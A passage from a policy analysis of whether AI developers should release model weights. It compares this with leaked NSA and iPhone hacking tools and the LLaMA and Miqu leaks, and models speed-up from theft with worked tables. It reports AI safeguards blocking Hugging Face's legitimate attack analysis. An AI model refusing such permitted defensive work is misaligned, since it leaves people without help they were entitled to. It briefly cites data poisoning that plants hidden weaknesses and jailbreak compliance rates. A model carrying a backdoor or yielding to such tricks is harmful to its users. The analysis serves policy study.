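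Microsoft could make this repair before the tools came out, but its customers were slow to install it. WannaCry came 59 days after the update, and more than 300,000 computers were still exposed. At the briefing, Bossert said that Russia and China had been hit badly. He attributed the uneven damage to differences in defences rather than to the attackers' choice of targets.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, compared the loss of the tools to the theft of Tomahawk missiles and argued that intelligence agencies should report flaws instead of hoarding them. Bossert replied that the government already disclosed almost 90% of the flaws it found and needed the rest for national security. Their disagreement resembles the one about AI laboratories, because in both cases an organisation that can't protect a secret exposes everyone else to the people who steal it, and the victims may not know they need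 protection.

### iPhone tools that changed hands

Stolen or purchased tools don't always stay with their first user. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) follows one set of iPhone hacking tools through 2025. In February, a customer of a commercial surveillance company was using the tools against selected targets. That summer, a suspected Russian spy group used them against people in Ukraine. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put them on many fake financial websites. Google doesn't know how the tools passed between these users but suspects an active second-hand market.

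The tools may have been American originally. Schneier (2026), in *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*, relays a TechCrunch report in which two former employees of the defence contractor L3Harris said that the company had developed at least part of Coruna. The report speculates that an employee sold it to the Russian government. In a similar, well-documented case, which prosecutors haven't publicly tied to Coruna, a former general manager at an American contractor, Peter Williams, admitted stealing eight components of hacking tools over three years and selling them to a Russian broker. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, the broker advertises that it resells to customers including the Russian government.

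According to the Google Threat Intelligence Group, several surveillance companies and suspected state groups had used a second set of iPhone hacking tools, DarkSword, since at least November 2025. Researchers announced its discovery in March 2026, and about a week later a version appeared on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. CyberScoop's *DarkSword's GitHub leak threatens to turn elite iPhone hacking into a tool* quotes Allan Liska of Recorded Future, who said that attacks on iPhones had until then been so expensive that they were mostly "the realm of nation-states".

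Apple had already fixed the flaws for people with up-to-date software, but as many as a quarter of iPhones still ran the older system that DarkSword attacked. Tom's Guide's *'Darksword' exploit just went global* (2026) points out that the leak also showed Apple and security companies how the attack worked. By May the leaked version was in wider use, according to Schneier's *DarkSword Malware* (2026). As with the NSA's tools, the leak gave little to the states that already had DarkSword, but it let criminals get the tool without finding or paying a seller.

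### Meta's LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, in February 2023. It didn't intend to publish the weights. People had to apply for them, and Meta said it would decide case by case, CyberScoop reported at the time. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* lists the eligible groups as approved researchers, government officials and members of civil society.

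The restriction lasted about a week. On March 3 someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. The weights then spread through BitTorrent, a system in which users download pieces of a file from one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down.

People built on the model quickly. On March 10 the developer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a free program that could run the smallest version on an ordinary laptop. Three days later researchers at Stanford announced Alpaca, which they had made for less than $600 by training that version on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. At the end of the month, academics from Berkeley and other universities presented Vicuna, trained on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. They published only the differences between its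 weights and LLaMA's, so anyone running Vicuna also needed a copy of LLaMA.

Some of this would have happened without the leak. The Stanford team were the sort of researchers Meta meant to supply, and could presumably have made Alpaca with an approved copy. When The Verge asked a developer who had promoted the model online whether he had used the 4chan files, he said he had downloaded the weights from Facebook itself, according to the transcript he published (shawwn, 2023). Gerganov could have written llama.cpp with an approved copy too, but far fewer people could have used the program. The leak mainly added hobbyists, who tested these programs, improved them and told others about them. How much it added depends on how many people Meta would have approved, a number the company hasn't disclosed.

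Later releases limited how much the leak sped up access for these hobbyists. On May 5 MosaicML published MPT-7B, an open-weight model that the company said was as good as the smallest LLaMA. Meta published Llama 2 on July 18. If both models would have come out on the same dates without the leak, it gave the public the small model about two months early and the larger ones at most four and a half months early. The true figures could be higher, because LLaMA's popularity after the leak may have encouraged Meta to publish its successor openly.

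A state would probably have gained less from the leak, because it needed only one cooperative person with an approved copy, and Meta was giving copies to researchers at many institutions. Even if the Chinese military researchers behind ChatBIT used a leaked copy, they could probably have got the same file from an academic within weeks.

Companies gained less from the leak than they would have from a release, because Meta had licensed the model for research only. *Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that bad actors would use the leaked weights while conscientious researchers obeyed the rules. Its example is the Stanford team, who withheld Alpaca's weights while they consulted Meta. In this respect a leak is worse than a release, because only the people who respect the licence get less from it.

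In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Mark Zuckerberg for an explanation. In their letter, published by Hawley (2023), they argue that Meta should have known the weights would spread, given the release's few protections. This seems fair, since anyone with an approved copy could pass it on and Meta could not take it back.

The senators also feared fraud, malware and harassment. But three months after the leak, the only uses of LLaMA they could cite were automated conversations on the dating app Tinder and Alpaca's public demonstration, which Stanford had withdrawn partly because it gave wrong answers. These uses were mild compared with the WannaCry attack, which began within four weeks of the EternalBlue leak. Some misuse of LLaMA surely went unseen. Still, EternalBlue gave attackers a specific capability they lacked, while LLaMA produced worse text than ChatGPT, which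 anyone could already use.

### A model leaked by a customer

The French developer Mistral had a similar experience. Around January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded an unknown model with 70 billion parameters to Hugging Face. It matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open-weight model, in most of the early tests described in The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, and in one it came second only to GPT-4.

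Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, soon confirmed that the leaked model was his company's. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that he blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The leaked copy was a compressed version of an old model, which Mistral had made by training Llama 2 further. It carried a watermark, which might help to identify the source of a leak but hadn't prevented this one. Mensch left a comment suggesting that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral, but he didn't demand that the files be taken down.

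He had reason to be relaxed about the leak, because Mistral had finished the model's main training in September 2023 and had better models on the way. On April 18, 2024, Meta published Llama 3, which included a stronger model of the same size, so the leak gave the public this level of ability less than three months early.

In both cases the weights apparently leaked through someone who had received them with permission, not through a break-in. The estimated 5% to 40% annual risk of theft by a state like China assumes that the developer keeps the weights to itself. A developer that sends them to hundreds of researchers or several customers faces a much higher risk, and the public may have them soon afterwards. The developer can avoid this by letting those researchers or customers use the model on its own servers.

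### One acquirer or all of them

Buckeye kept its stolen hacking tools secret for years, as thieves usually do with something valuable. The Shadow Brokers released theirs publicly, which made the tools available to everyone at once and showed defenders what they had to defend against. Even if China will steal a model anyway, releasing it openly could still help North Korea, Iran or a criminal gang a great deal.

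Stolen tools can spread to other groups or become public. Coruna reached at least three groups in less than a year without anyone publishing it. The Shadow Brokers first tried to sell their collection and then gave it away. A thief could also sell stolen model weights or give them away, and a hostile government might even publish them to hurt the company that made them. Withholding a model therefore leaves some chance that everyone will eventually get it, but selling or publishing the weights takes time, and the thief may never do either.

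Defenders can do less about published model weights than about published hacking tools. EternalBlue was useless against any computer that had Microsoft's Windows update, but no update can make a published model stop working. Defenders can use the model to look for flaws in their own software, but so can attackers, and ordinary organisations are often slow to act on warnings. WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft released the update, and many organisations had still not installed it. Defenders also learn less from the publication of a model if its developer already sells access to it, because they can already see what it can do.

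Unlike the NSA's tools, large models need expensive hardware. EternalBlue ran on any laptop, as the smallest LLaMA soon did, but few amateurs could afford to run a model the size of Kimi K3. A small state could. If a developer published a leading model at launch, that state would have the model's hacking abilities roughly four to seven months sooner, which is the gap AISI measured between open and closed models.

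## Calculating the speed-up in worked cases

The estimate that a small state would gain a model's hacking abilities four to seven months sooner assumes that it would never steal the weights. An acquirer with good spies might steal them at any time during the wait, which shortens the speed-up. A formula gives the average for one acquirer from three inputs:

- *L* is the catch-up lag in years, the time the acquirer would need to match the model without the release and without theft.
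- *r* is the theft rate, which the formula treats as constant.
- *q* is the chance that the acquirer had already stolen the weights before the release date.

If the acquirer takes equally long to put the model to use however it gets it, then

speed-up = (1 − *q*) × (1 − e^(−*rL*)) / *r*

### Where the formula comes from

Suppose the developer withholds the model and nobody has stolen it yet. The acquirer gets the capability when it steals the model or catches up by itself, whichever happens first. A release would have given it the weights on the release date, so the speed-up is the time from that date to the earlier of the two events. Absorption takes the same time in both cases, so it cancels out.

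Nobody knows when the spies would succeed. If the rate of theft is a constant *r*, the chance that they still haven't succeeded after *t* years is e^(−*rt*). Each day of the wait counts in proportion to the chance that the acquirer still lacks the model on that day. If the chance of theft is 20% a year, the release date counts as a full day and a day four months later counts as 0.93 of a day. Integrating e^(−*rt*) from 0 to *L*, the time when the acquirer catches up, gives a total of (1 − e^(−*rL*)) / *r*.

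Medical statisticians use the same quantity to compare treatments. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, define it as the average survival time up to a fixed date, which equals the area under the survival curve to that point. Here the fixed date is the day the acquirer catches up, and "survival" means the weights are still secret.

In the formula, 1 − e^(−*rL*) is the chance that the acquirer steals the weights before it catches up, and 1/*r* is the average wait for a theft if the acquirer had no other route. The factor 1 − *q* excludes cases in which the acquirer already has the weights and so gains nothing from a release.

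A yearly chance of theft differs from a yearly rate. If the chance of at least one theft within a year is *p*, the rate is *r* = −ln(1 − *p*), which follows from the equation Commey uses for the chance of acquisition by a given date. A 20% chance corresponds to a rate of 0.223 a year and a 90% chance to a rate of 2.303.

The speed-up can't exceed *L*, because the acquirer would catch up by then anyway. It also can't exceed 1/*r*, the average wait for a theft. If the chance of theft is 90% a year, that wait is 5.2 months, so the speed-up is less than 5.2 months even for an acquirer that would need ten years to build the model. For an acquirer that doesn't already have an equally good model, the speed-up falls to zero only if theft is nearly immediate or has already happened.

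### Theft matters most when the lag is long

The table gives the speed-up in months for some illustrative inputs, with *q* at zero.

| Yearly chance of theft | 4-month lag | 8-month lag | 24-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.0 | 7.9 | 22.8 |
| 20% | 3.9 | 7.4 | 19.4 |
| 40% | 3.7 | 6.8 | 15.0 |
| 90% | 2.8 | 4.1 | 5.2 |

The lags of four and eight months are the ends of the range estimated earlier for China, whose chance of stealing the weights was estimated at 5% to 40%. The 90% row is far above that range and shows the speed-up if the critics of laboratory security are right. For other values of *q*, the speed-up is the figure in the table multiplied by 1 − *q*. With a four-month lag, a 90% chance of theft and a *q* of one half, it is 1.4 months.

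If the acquirer is four months behind, raising the yearly chance of theft from 20% to 90% shortens the speed-up from open release by only about a month, because spies have little time to succeed before the acquirer catches up anyway. With a 24-month lag, the same change shortens it by 14 months. Theft therefore reduces the delay from secrecy most when the acquirer would otherwise take a long time to catch up.

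This weakens the argument that secrecy is useless because China will steal the weights. China probably has the best chance of stealing them, but it also has one of the shortest lags. With a lag of six months, raising the chance of theft from 5% to 40% changes the speed-up by less than three weeks. The argument would be stronger for a state with excellent hackers and a weak AI industry, if nobody else published good models.

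The results depend somewhat on the assumption that the acquirer catches up on a known date. Commey instead treats every route, including the acquirer's own work, as something that might succeed at any time, and adds up the rates. If catching up takes four months on average, the speed-up is 3.7 months with a 20% chance of theft and 2.3 months with a 90% chance. If it takes 24 months on average, the speed-ups are 17 and 4 months. All four figures are a little lower than those in the table but follow the same pattern. Commey notes that nobody has measured the real rates.

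The assumption of a constant theft rate can matter more. If a spy is already in place, most of the risk may fall in the first week. With a 40% chance of theft in that week and none afterwards, a four-month lag gives a speed-up of about 2.4 months, compared with 3.7 in the table. The simplest way to allow for this is to include the early risk in *q*.

### A leading state with its own laboratories

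For China, a lag of six months and a 15% yearly chance of theft are reasonable single estimates. If the developer tests the finished model in-house for three months before release, the same theft rate implies a 4% chance that China has the weights by the release date. The formula gives a speed-up of 5.8 months without this early risk and 5.5 months with it.

The speed-up is 3.2 months with a four-month lag and a 40% yearly chance of theft, and 7.8 months with an eight-month lag and a 5% chance. Most of the difference comes from the lag, so an analyst with limited time should study how quickly China catches up rather than how good its spies are. Even a 90% yearly chance of theft, which would make *q* 44% after three months of testing, leaves a speed-up of two months if the lag is six months. Only theft about as frequent as Andreessen's nightly downloads would bring the speed-up close to zero.

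The lag may be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that the United States had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and that American developers had improved their defences against distillation. It estimated the gap at three to six months, possibly growing to nine. With a nine-month lag and the other inputs unchanged, a release would speed up China's acquisition by about eight months. AISI measured lags of six to ten months in hacking for most of 2025, so a nine-month lag would have a precedent. But the measurements for 2026 are all below nine months, and Chinese developers have worked around shortages before.

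All of these figures assume that the developer would otherwise sell access to the model from the same day.

### A company or small state that waits for the next open model

Many acquirers can neither steal a leading model nor build one. For them, *r* and *q* are close to zero, so the speed-up is *L*, the time until someone else publishes an equally good model.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open models trailed closed ones on December 3. For each open model, he looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If these gaps persist, an open American release would give a company willing to use Chinese models the capability about three months sooner. A defence contractor that can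 only use American models would get it about six months sooner.

These waits are short because several developers now publish strong models. In May 2020, OpenAI published a description of its large language model GPT-3 but didn't release the weights. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* found that DeepMind produced a better model seven months later, but that the public had to wait 23 months for an open model as good as GPT-3. An open release of GPT-3 would have given people who depended on open models a model that good nearly two years sooner, but would have saved DeepMind at most seven months.

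Other developers' decisions can therefore greatly change the result. Suppose two developers have equally good models, and nobody else will publish one for 24 months. If the second developer will publish next month, a release by the first today speeds up acquisition by one month. If the second will never publish, the same release speeds it up by 24 months. If both withheld their models, small states would wait two years, even though each developer might say that its own decision makes only a month's difference because the other will publish anyway.

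A developer may also openly release a model it first kept closed. Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026 and published an open version that autumn, according to The Indian Express' *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play*. Anyone waiting for an open version got it about six months after the launch. But three Chinese open models scored higher on a test of command-line coding, so the release probably saved little time on that kind of work for users willing to use Chinese models.

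Scores on the release date may not show whether two models are equally good. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing a new open model with what is already cheap and accessible, but warns that this comparison doesn't determine how much harm the release could cause later, because users can train the model further. If the new model is easier to adapt than the closest alternative, a hostile state or rival company waiting for it may gain more time than the scores suggest.

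### A published training method

A training method is spread across code, internal documents and the heads of a few dozen employees, rather than stored in a single file. Suppose a method consists of five tricks, and each has an independent 50% chance of leaking within a year. There is a 97% chance that at least one leaks, but only a 3% chance that all five do. The theft rate for a method therefore depends heavily on how much of it a rival needs, and is harder to estimate than the rate for weights.

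Suppose a rival laboratory would need twelve months to find an equally good method by itself, and has a 60% yearly chance of learning enough from the developer's former employees or from conversations at conferences. The formula gives a speed-up of 7.9 months.

This is how much sooner the rival would know the method, and it still has to train a model. If it can start at once, publication also brings the finished model forward by 7.9 months. But if it has to wait six months for chips in any case, knowing the method during those six months doesn't help. Only the time from month six to month twelve counts, and the rival may well have learned the method by then. The speed-up falls to 3.0 months:

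(e^(−0.5*r*) − e^(−*r*)) / *r*, with *r* = 0.916

If the chips are a year or more away, the speed-up is zero, much as the plans for a plutonium bomb couldn't save Soviet scientists time while they waited for plutonium. A method that reduces the number of chips needed is an exception, because the rival may be able to start with the chips it has. The speed-up then rises again towards 7.9 months.

Publishing a method can also help rivals for longer than publishing one set of weights. A rival that learns to train twice as efficiently can use the method for its next model too, while weights become less valuable as better models appear.

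### Common errors

People often overlook that a release can speed up acquisition even when theft is practically inevitable. If an acquirer has a 90% chance each year of stealing the weights, it has a 99% chance of stealing them within two years. But if it would need 24 months to catch up by itself, a release would still give it the model five months sooner on average.

Another mistake is to calculate the speed-up for one acquirer when a release serves many. If China already has the weights, its speed-up is zero, but twenty small states and companies waiting for the next open model might each gain three months. An average would hide this difference, so it's better to list each acquirer's speed-up separately. Commey compares how much a release adds to each actor's expected capability by a chosen date. A state with an 86% chance of having found a substitute within a year gains only 14% of the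 model's usefulness at that point, while an amateur with a 10% chance gains 90%.

It's also easy to count distillation twice, because the measured lags already include it. If an analyst starts with a measured lag of 24 months and a 20% chance of theft, then adds a separate 50% yearly chance of copying the model through distillation, the estimated speed-up wrongly falls from 19 months to 11. With a four-month lag, the error is only about two weeks.

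An estimate for one model can be misleading if the decision is about a policy. Suppose a developer releases a new model every six months for three years, and China always takes six months to match it. Withholding one model keeps China behind for at most six months, but withholding all six would leave it without the newest model for nearly the whole three years. If there is a 15% yearly chance of theft and the thefts are independent, China would lack the newest model about 96% of the time.

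However, thefts may not be independent, because a spy who breaks in once may be able to take every later model too. If one break-in gives China all of them, China would lack the newest model only about 79% of the time. Theft is therefore a more serious objection to a long policy of secrecy than to withholding a single model, for the same reason that it matters more when the lag is long.

### When a few months matter

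A few months are valuable if somebody can finish something important in that time. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were each testing models they had not yet released when their researchers discovered weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. Both companies informed the US government and decided to move their own systems to newer, unaffected encryption by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026).

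The statement is from December 5, so the companies gave themselves at most seven months. If they had published the models that day, anyone with enough hardware could have started looking for the same weaknesses before most of that work was done. If the companies withhold the models and rivals need six months to catch up, the companies can protect at least their critical systems, which they plan to move first. An organisation that needs three years for the same upgrade would still be exposed for two and a half years after rivals catch up.

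American security agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but they expected criminals and hostile states to get such capabilities too and wanted companies to upgrade before then, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. In July, AISI had similarly warned that the shrinking gap between open and closed models left defenders less time to prepare for hacking, The Decoder reported.

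How much a delay helps depends on its length and on how quickly defenders act. In one of Commey's examples, selected defenders get a model a year before everyone else but need two years on average to put protection in place, while the adversary needs three months on average to find a substitute. The defenders have only an 11% chance of finishing first, and even with unlimited time their chance would still be about 11%. If the defenders needed a month and a half on average, their chance would be about 67%.

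*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a mathematical model of attackers and defenders competing over software flaws, likewise finds that the benefit comes from the gap between the two sides' AI models, not from how capable the models are. If both sides get a better AI model on the same day, defenders can write patches faster, but attackers are also ready sooner and users don't install the patches any faster.

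A delay of a few months matters much less when nobody can use the time or when the harm lasts for decades. The NSA said that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt later, according to Associated Press' *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026). New encryption doesn't protect messages that a foreign intelligence service has already recorded. If a released model helped the service read them, withholding the model for six months would only delay this by six months. That would help little if the messages name agents who will be in danger for twenty years.

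A government that wants AI to watch its population will probably use it for decades, so getting one model six months earlier changes little. But it could matter a great deal if an uprising happens in those six months.

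## Choosing between release, delay and secrecy

A developer can publish a finished model right away, sell access at once and publish the weights some months later, offer the model only to customers it has checked, or use it only in-house. A government can also make part of this decision by law.

### Publishing at launch or later

If the developer publishes the weights at launch, every acquirer avoids its entire wait for the capability. If the developer sells access at launch but publishes the weights later, an acquirer gains only the time between publication and the day it would have had the capability anyway. The table shows this remaining speed-up in months, assuming a 15% yearly chance of theft by China and no chance of theft by a small state.

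| Weights published | China, 6-month lag | China, 9-month lag | Small state, next open model in 3 months | Small state, next open model in 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 5.8 | 8.5 | 3 | 24 |
| After 3 months | 2.8 | 5.5 | 0 | 21 |
| After 6 months | 0 | 2.7 | 0 | 18 |
| After 12 months | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

A fixed delay of six months would be enough to avoid speeding up China at its present lag, but would barely help against a small state that would have no other model to download for two years. The developer could instead wait until rivals have matched the model, so that publishing it would not speed them up.

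A developer that waits to release a model's weights until its rivals have matched the model will have difficulty telling when they have. DeepSeek V4 Pro looked six months closer to American models on the tests DeepSeek published than on CAISI's, so a developer that relied on the published tests would release its weights about six months too early. The developer also has to decide which rivals must have caught up. If Alibaba builds an equally good model and keeps it closed, China has the capability but North Korea may not, so a release could still help North Korea.

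*Beyond the Binary* proposes instead that a model's openness should depend on a risk assessment and demonstrated safety. This standard could lead to a stricter decision, because a model that China has already matched may still be dangerous in the hands of amateurs.

Waiting means the public always gets an older model. This matters little for translating documents, but it could matter a lot to someone defending a network against attackers with newer tools. A developer that always waits also never offers the best open model, so customers who want the best one will go to another developer.

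### Access without the weights

If the developer offers the model only to vetted users on its own servers, a hostile state has no file to download. It might still distil the model through an approved customer's account, but a few hundred known customers are easier to watch than the 24,000 fraudulent accounts Anthropic reported in February 2026. This protection fails if users receive the file itself, as when LLaMA leaked after Meta shared it with approved researchers.

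Access restrictions hurt people who aren't on the approved list or whose requests look suspicious. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company asked leading American models for help analysing the attack, but their safeguards blocked the requests. Its staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model they could run on their own servers, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. Hugging Face is well known and could probably have got approval in advance, but a hospital might not think of applying until it was already under attack.

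Keeping the model in-house under strong security gives hostile states the least help, since outsiders can't distil it and spies have fewer copies to steal. But the extra security delays rivals only briefly if they will soon catch up without stealing anything. The developer also gives up its revenue from the model, and no one else can use it.

### Export controls on models

The United States first tried to control weights by law in January 2025, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued what became known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule also covered chips. According to a summary on JD Supra, it set a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

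The rule exempted published weights, so a company might have needed a licence to send a file to one customer in India but not to post the same file for the whole world. That looks backwards if the aim is to delay hostile states. One practical reason for the exemption is that nobody can enforce a licence on a file that anyone can copy. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, makes the same point.

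The control on weights never had much effect. Companies had to comply from May 15, 2025, according to GAO, which audits the government for Congress. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The administration didn't enforce the rule. BIS formally removed the control on weights and most of the other provisions on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

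Meanwhile, the department had used export controls against two closed models. On June 12, 2026, it told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not check each user's nationality in real time. Lawfare reports that officials were worried about a possible way around the models' restrictions on hacking, and that this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips. Fable 5 returned to service on July 1.

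The order affected models that nobody could download, so it couldn't change how much an open release would speed up rivals. At most it interrupted distillation for under three weeks. Its legal basis is also open to question. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power is not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Someone who queries a model on an American server doesn't receive the software either.

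### Controls after publication

Khawam accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but he argues that export controls can still work at other chokepoints. The most obvious candidate is computing power, because a downloaded model is useless without chips, and chips are much harder to copy than files.

The rule that ended the control on weights also tightened the control on rented chips. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide companies based in China and certain other countries with more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips (12 million units on the department's scale). They also need a licence for most sales of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes for smuggling. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority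 for every part of the rule, since Congress has not passed a bill that would clearly provide it.

Even if the rule holds up, it restricts training much more than use. Sixteen H200s can run Kimi K3, so a data centre could rent 47 such sets to Chinese customers without exceeding the limit. A training run the size of Kimi K2.5's, however, would take 760 H200s over seven months, assuming they reached 40% of their rated speed. The limit would therefore barely affect a military unit that wants a downloaded model for a few hundred analysts, but it would hinder a company that wants to train the next leading model.

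If controls on rented chips work, they will lengthen China's lag and make an open American release more valuable to it. In the table above, the speed-up from publishing at launch is 5.8 months with a six-month lag and 8.5 months with a nine-month lag. American companies that published such models at launch would remove the delay that their own government had lengthened.

An article in Just Security accepts that export controls may buy time, but argues that they can no longer determine who leads in AI because open releases spread innovation around the world. That may be true, but it is a weak objection to controls meant only to gain a few months.

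### American proposals on Chinese models

American officials have also considered how to keep American companies from using Chinese models. In 2025 the Commerce Department looked at adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have cut Americans off from their technology unless they had a licence. By July 2026, officials were considering cybersecurity warnings and limits on government purchases instead of a ban, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which cites an Axios report. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that no laboratory had been added to the list over distillation by mid-October.

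In November the administration was considering a rule that would make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* calls this a "name and shame" campaign and reports that officials had not punished the Chinese developers, although in July Treasury Secretary Bessent had threatened sanctions over distillation. Two House committee chairmen were also investigating American companies' use of Chinese AI. One of the government's own websites used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

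These measures wouldn't slow a hostile state, which could keep downloading the same files. But they would make secrecy more harmful at home. If American developers withhold their weights and the government discourages the use of Chinese ones, small American firms have fewer models to choose from.

The administration's voluntary review of new AI systems before release doesn't cover open models. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration may want more American open models to compete with Chinese ones. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told companies in August that they might extend the review to open models. The exemption is odd from a security point of view, since a developer can restrict or switch off a closed model, but not an open one, if problems appear after release.

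### Customers who turn to Chinese models

Critics of secrecy have plenty of evidence that people who want model weights often choose Chinese ones. According to figures the Manhattan Institute collected, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American models. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models handled 1.2% of the text in late 2024. By April 2026, models from Chinese laboratories handled more than 45%.

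Governments also want access to model weights. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclose their method, 23 used an existing open-weight model for at least part of the work. They could not have done this with a model available only through a paid service. The count doesn't show how many of the models were Chinese.

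The Fable 5 shutdown gave foreign customers another reason to prefer models they could keep. The day after the American government's order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that companies in any country could download it. Z.ai must have started training the model before the order, but the order made that offer more attractive. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen.

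These figures show that Chinese models are popular, but not how much of that is due to American secrecy. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, because they can easily switch to a cheaper model and large companies often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The Manhattan Institute thinks Chinese models win largely on price, but also because American open releases are irregular and so hard for developers to plan around. If so, publishing one leading American model at launch might not win many customers back.

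Using Chinese models also carries risks. CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests that used common tricks to get round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a request mentioned subjects such as Tibet. However, there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a hidden weakness in any of these models.

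The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that Europe would only swap one dependency for another if it adopted Chinese models uncritically. An article in Lawfare compares these models to the cheap telecoms equipment that Chinese companies sold to poorer countries, and points out that Ethiopia needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to regain some bargaining power. The comparison is imperfect because a downloaded model keeps working even if the developer or its government turns hostile, but a country using it would still depend on the developer for the next version.

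Defenders of secrecy can reply that withholding a model does customers little harm if they have a good substitute. A company that switches from Claude to GLM gets a somewhat worse model. But Iran can use the same substitutes, so withholding the American model wouldn't delay it much either. If there are no good substitutes, secrecy does a lot of harm to small firms and allies and also delays hostile states more. Critics overstate their case when they say both that everyone already has a good Chinese model and that secrecy leaves small firms with nothing. Supporters of secrecy also overstate theirs when they claim it can cause a long delay without doing any harm.

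### Concentration and outside scrutiny

Secrecy also leaves decisions about AI to a few companies. In a July 2026 industry letter, Microsoft (2026) argues that American leadership depends on a strong open ecosystem rather than on a single frontier model. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* adds that customers with their own copy of a model can control their data and avoid being tied to one supplier. Both companies have a financial interest in open models, because Microsoft rents out servers and Nvidia sells chips. The letter concedes that developers cannot control weights after release. It doesn't mention China, as CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) points out.

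Open weights reduce some kinds of market power. Any company with servers can offer an open model, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it, and nobody has to accept the developer's terms of service. But publishing weights does little to help others build their own models. Only a handful of companies could train a successor, and they would still decide what it can do and whether to publish it. Bostrom's worry about leaders with many close rivals is also a reason to tolerate some concentration near the dangerous stage.

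Scrutiny is an argument for release because outsiders can test a published model without its developer's permission. CAISI found, for example, that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. This held even when CAISI ran the downloaded weights itself, so DeepSeek's own service could not have been solely responsible. An independent researcher studying a closed model depends on a service that the developer can change or withdraw.

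Closed models can get outside scrutiny too. AISI and CAISI test them, and a developer can let inspectors examine the weights on its own premises. Publishing the weights also doesn't reveal what a model was trained on. Anthropic and AISI have shown that as few as 250 poisoned documents in the training data can give a model a hidden weakness, and the Manhattan Institute considers it difficult or even impossible to verify that a downloaded model has none. Secrecy still limits scrutiny, though, because official testing by invitation leaves out most academics and small security firms.

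### Antitrust protection in exchange for releases

In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute proposed a compromise. American developers want to cooperate against theft and distillation, but agreements between competitors may break antitrust law, so the developers have asked Congress for a safe harbour, a legal guarantee that they won't be penalised under that law for such cooperation. Under the proposal, any company that claimed this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, provided that each model first passed an independent risk evaluation.

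This would answer the complaint that nobody can plan around American releases. The institute admits the models would have to be good enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish and no threat to existing companies' intellectual property. It believes this leaves a narrow range of suitable models.

The range may be even narrower for anyone who also wants to avoid speeding up China's progress. Releasing a model more capable than every Chinese one gives China something new, even if the model does well in a risk evaluation. But if Chinese models win mainly on price, an American model of equal quality might attract plenty of customers because it is cheap and comes from a supplier they trust more. American developers could then delay each release until China had caught up.

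The two sides of the bargain also affect each other. Suppose the companies agree to publish each model six months after launch because China is six months behind. If their cooperation against distillation then widens the lag to nine months, each release will speed up China by 2.7 months. The schedule would need regular adjustment, which would make it less predictable. Evaluators with the power to stop a release would also make it less predictable.

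### China's choice about its own models

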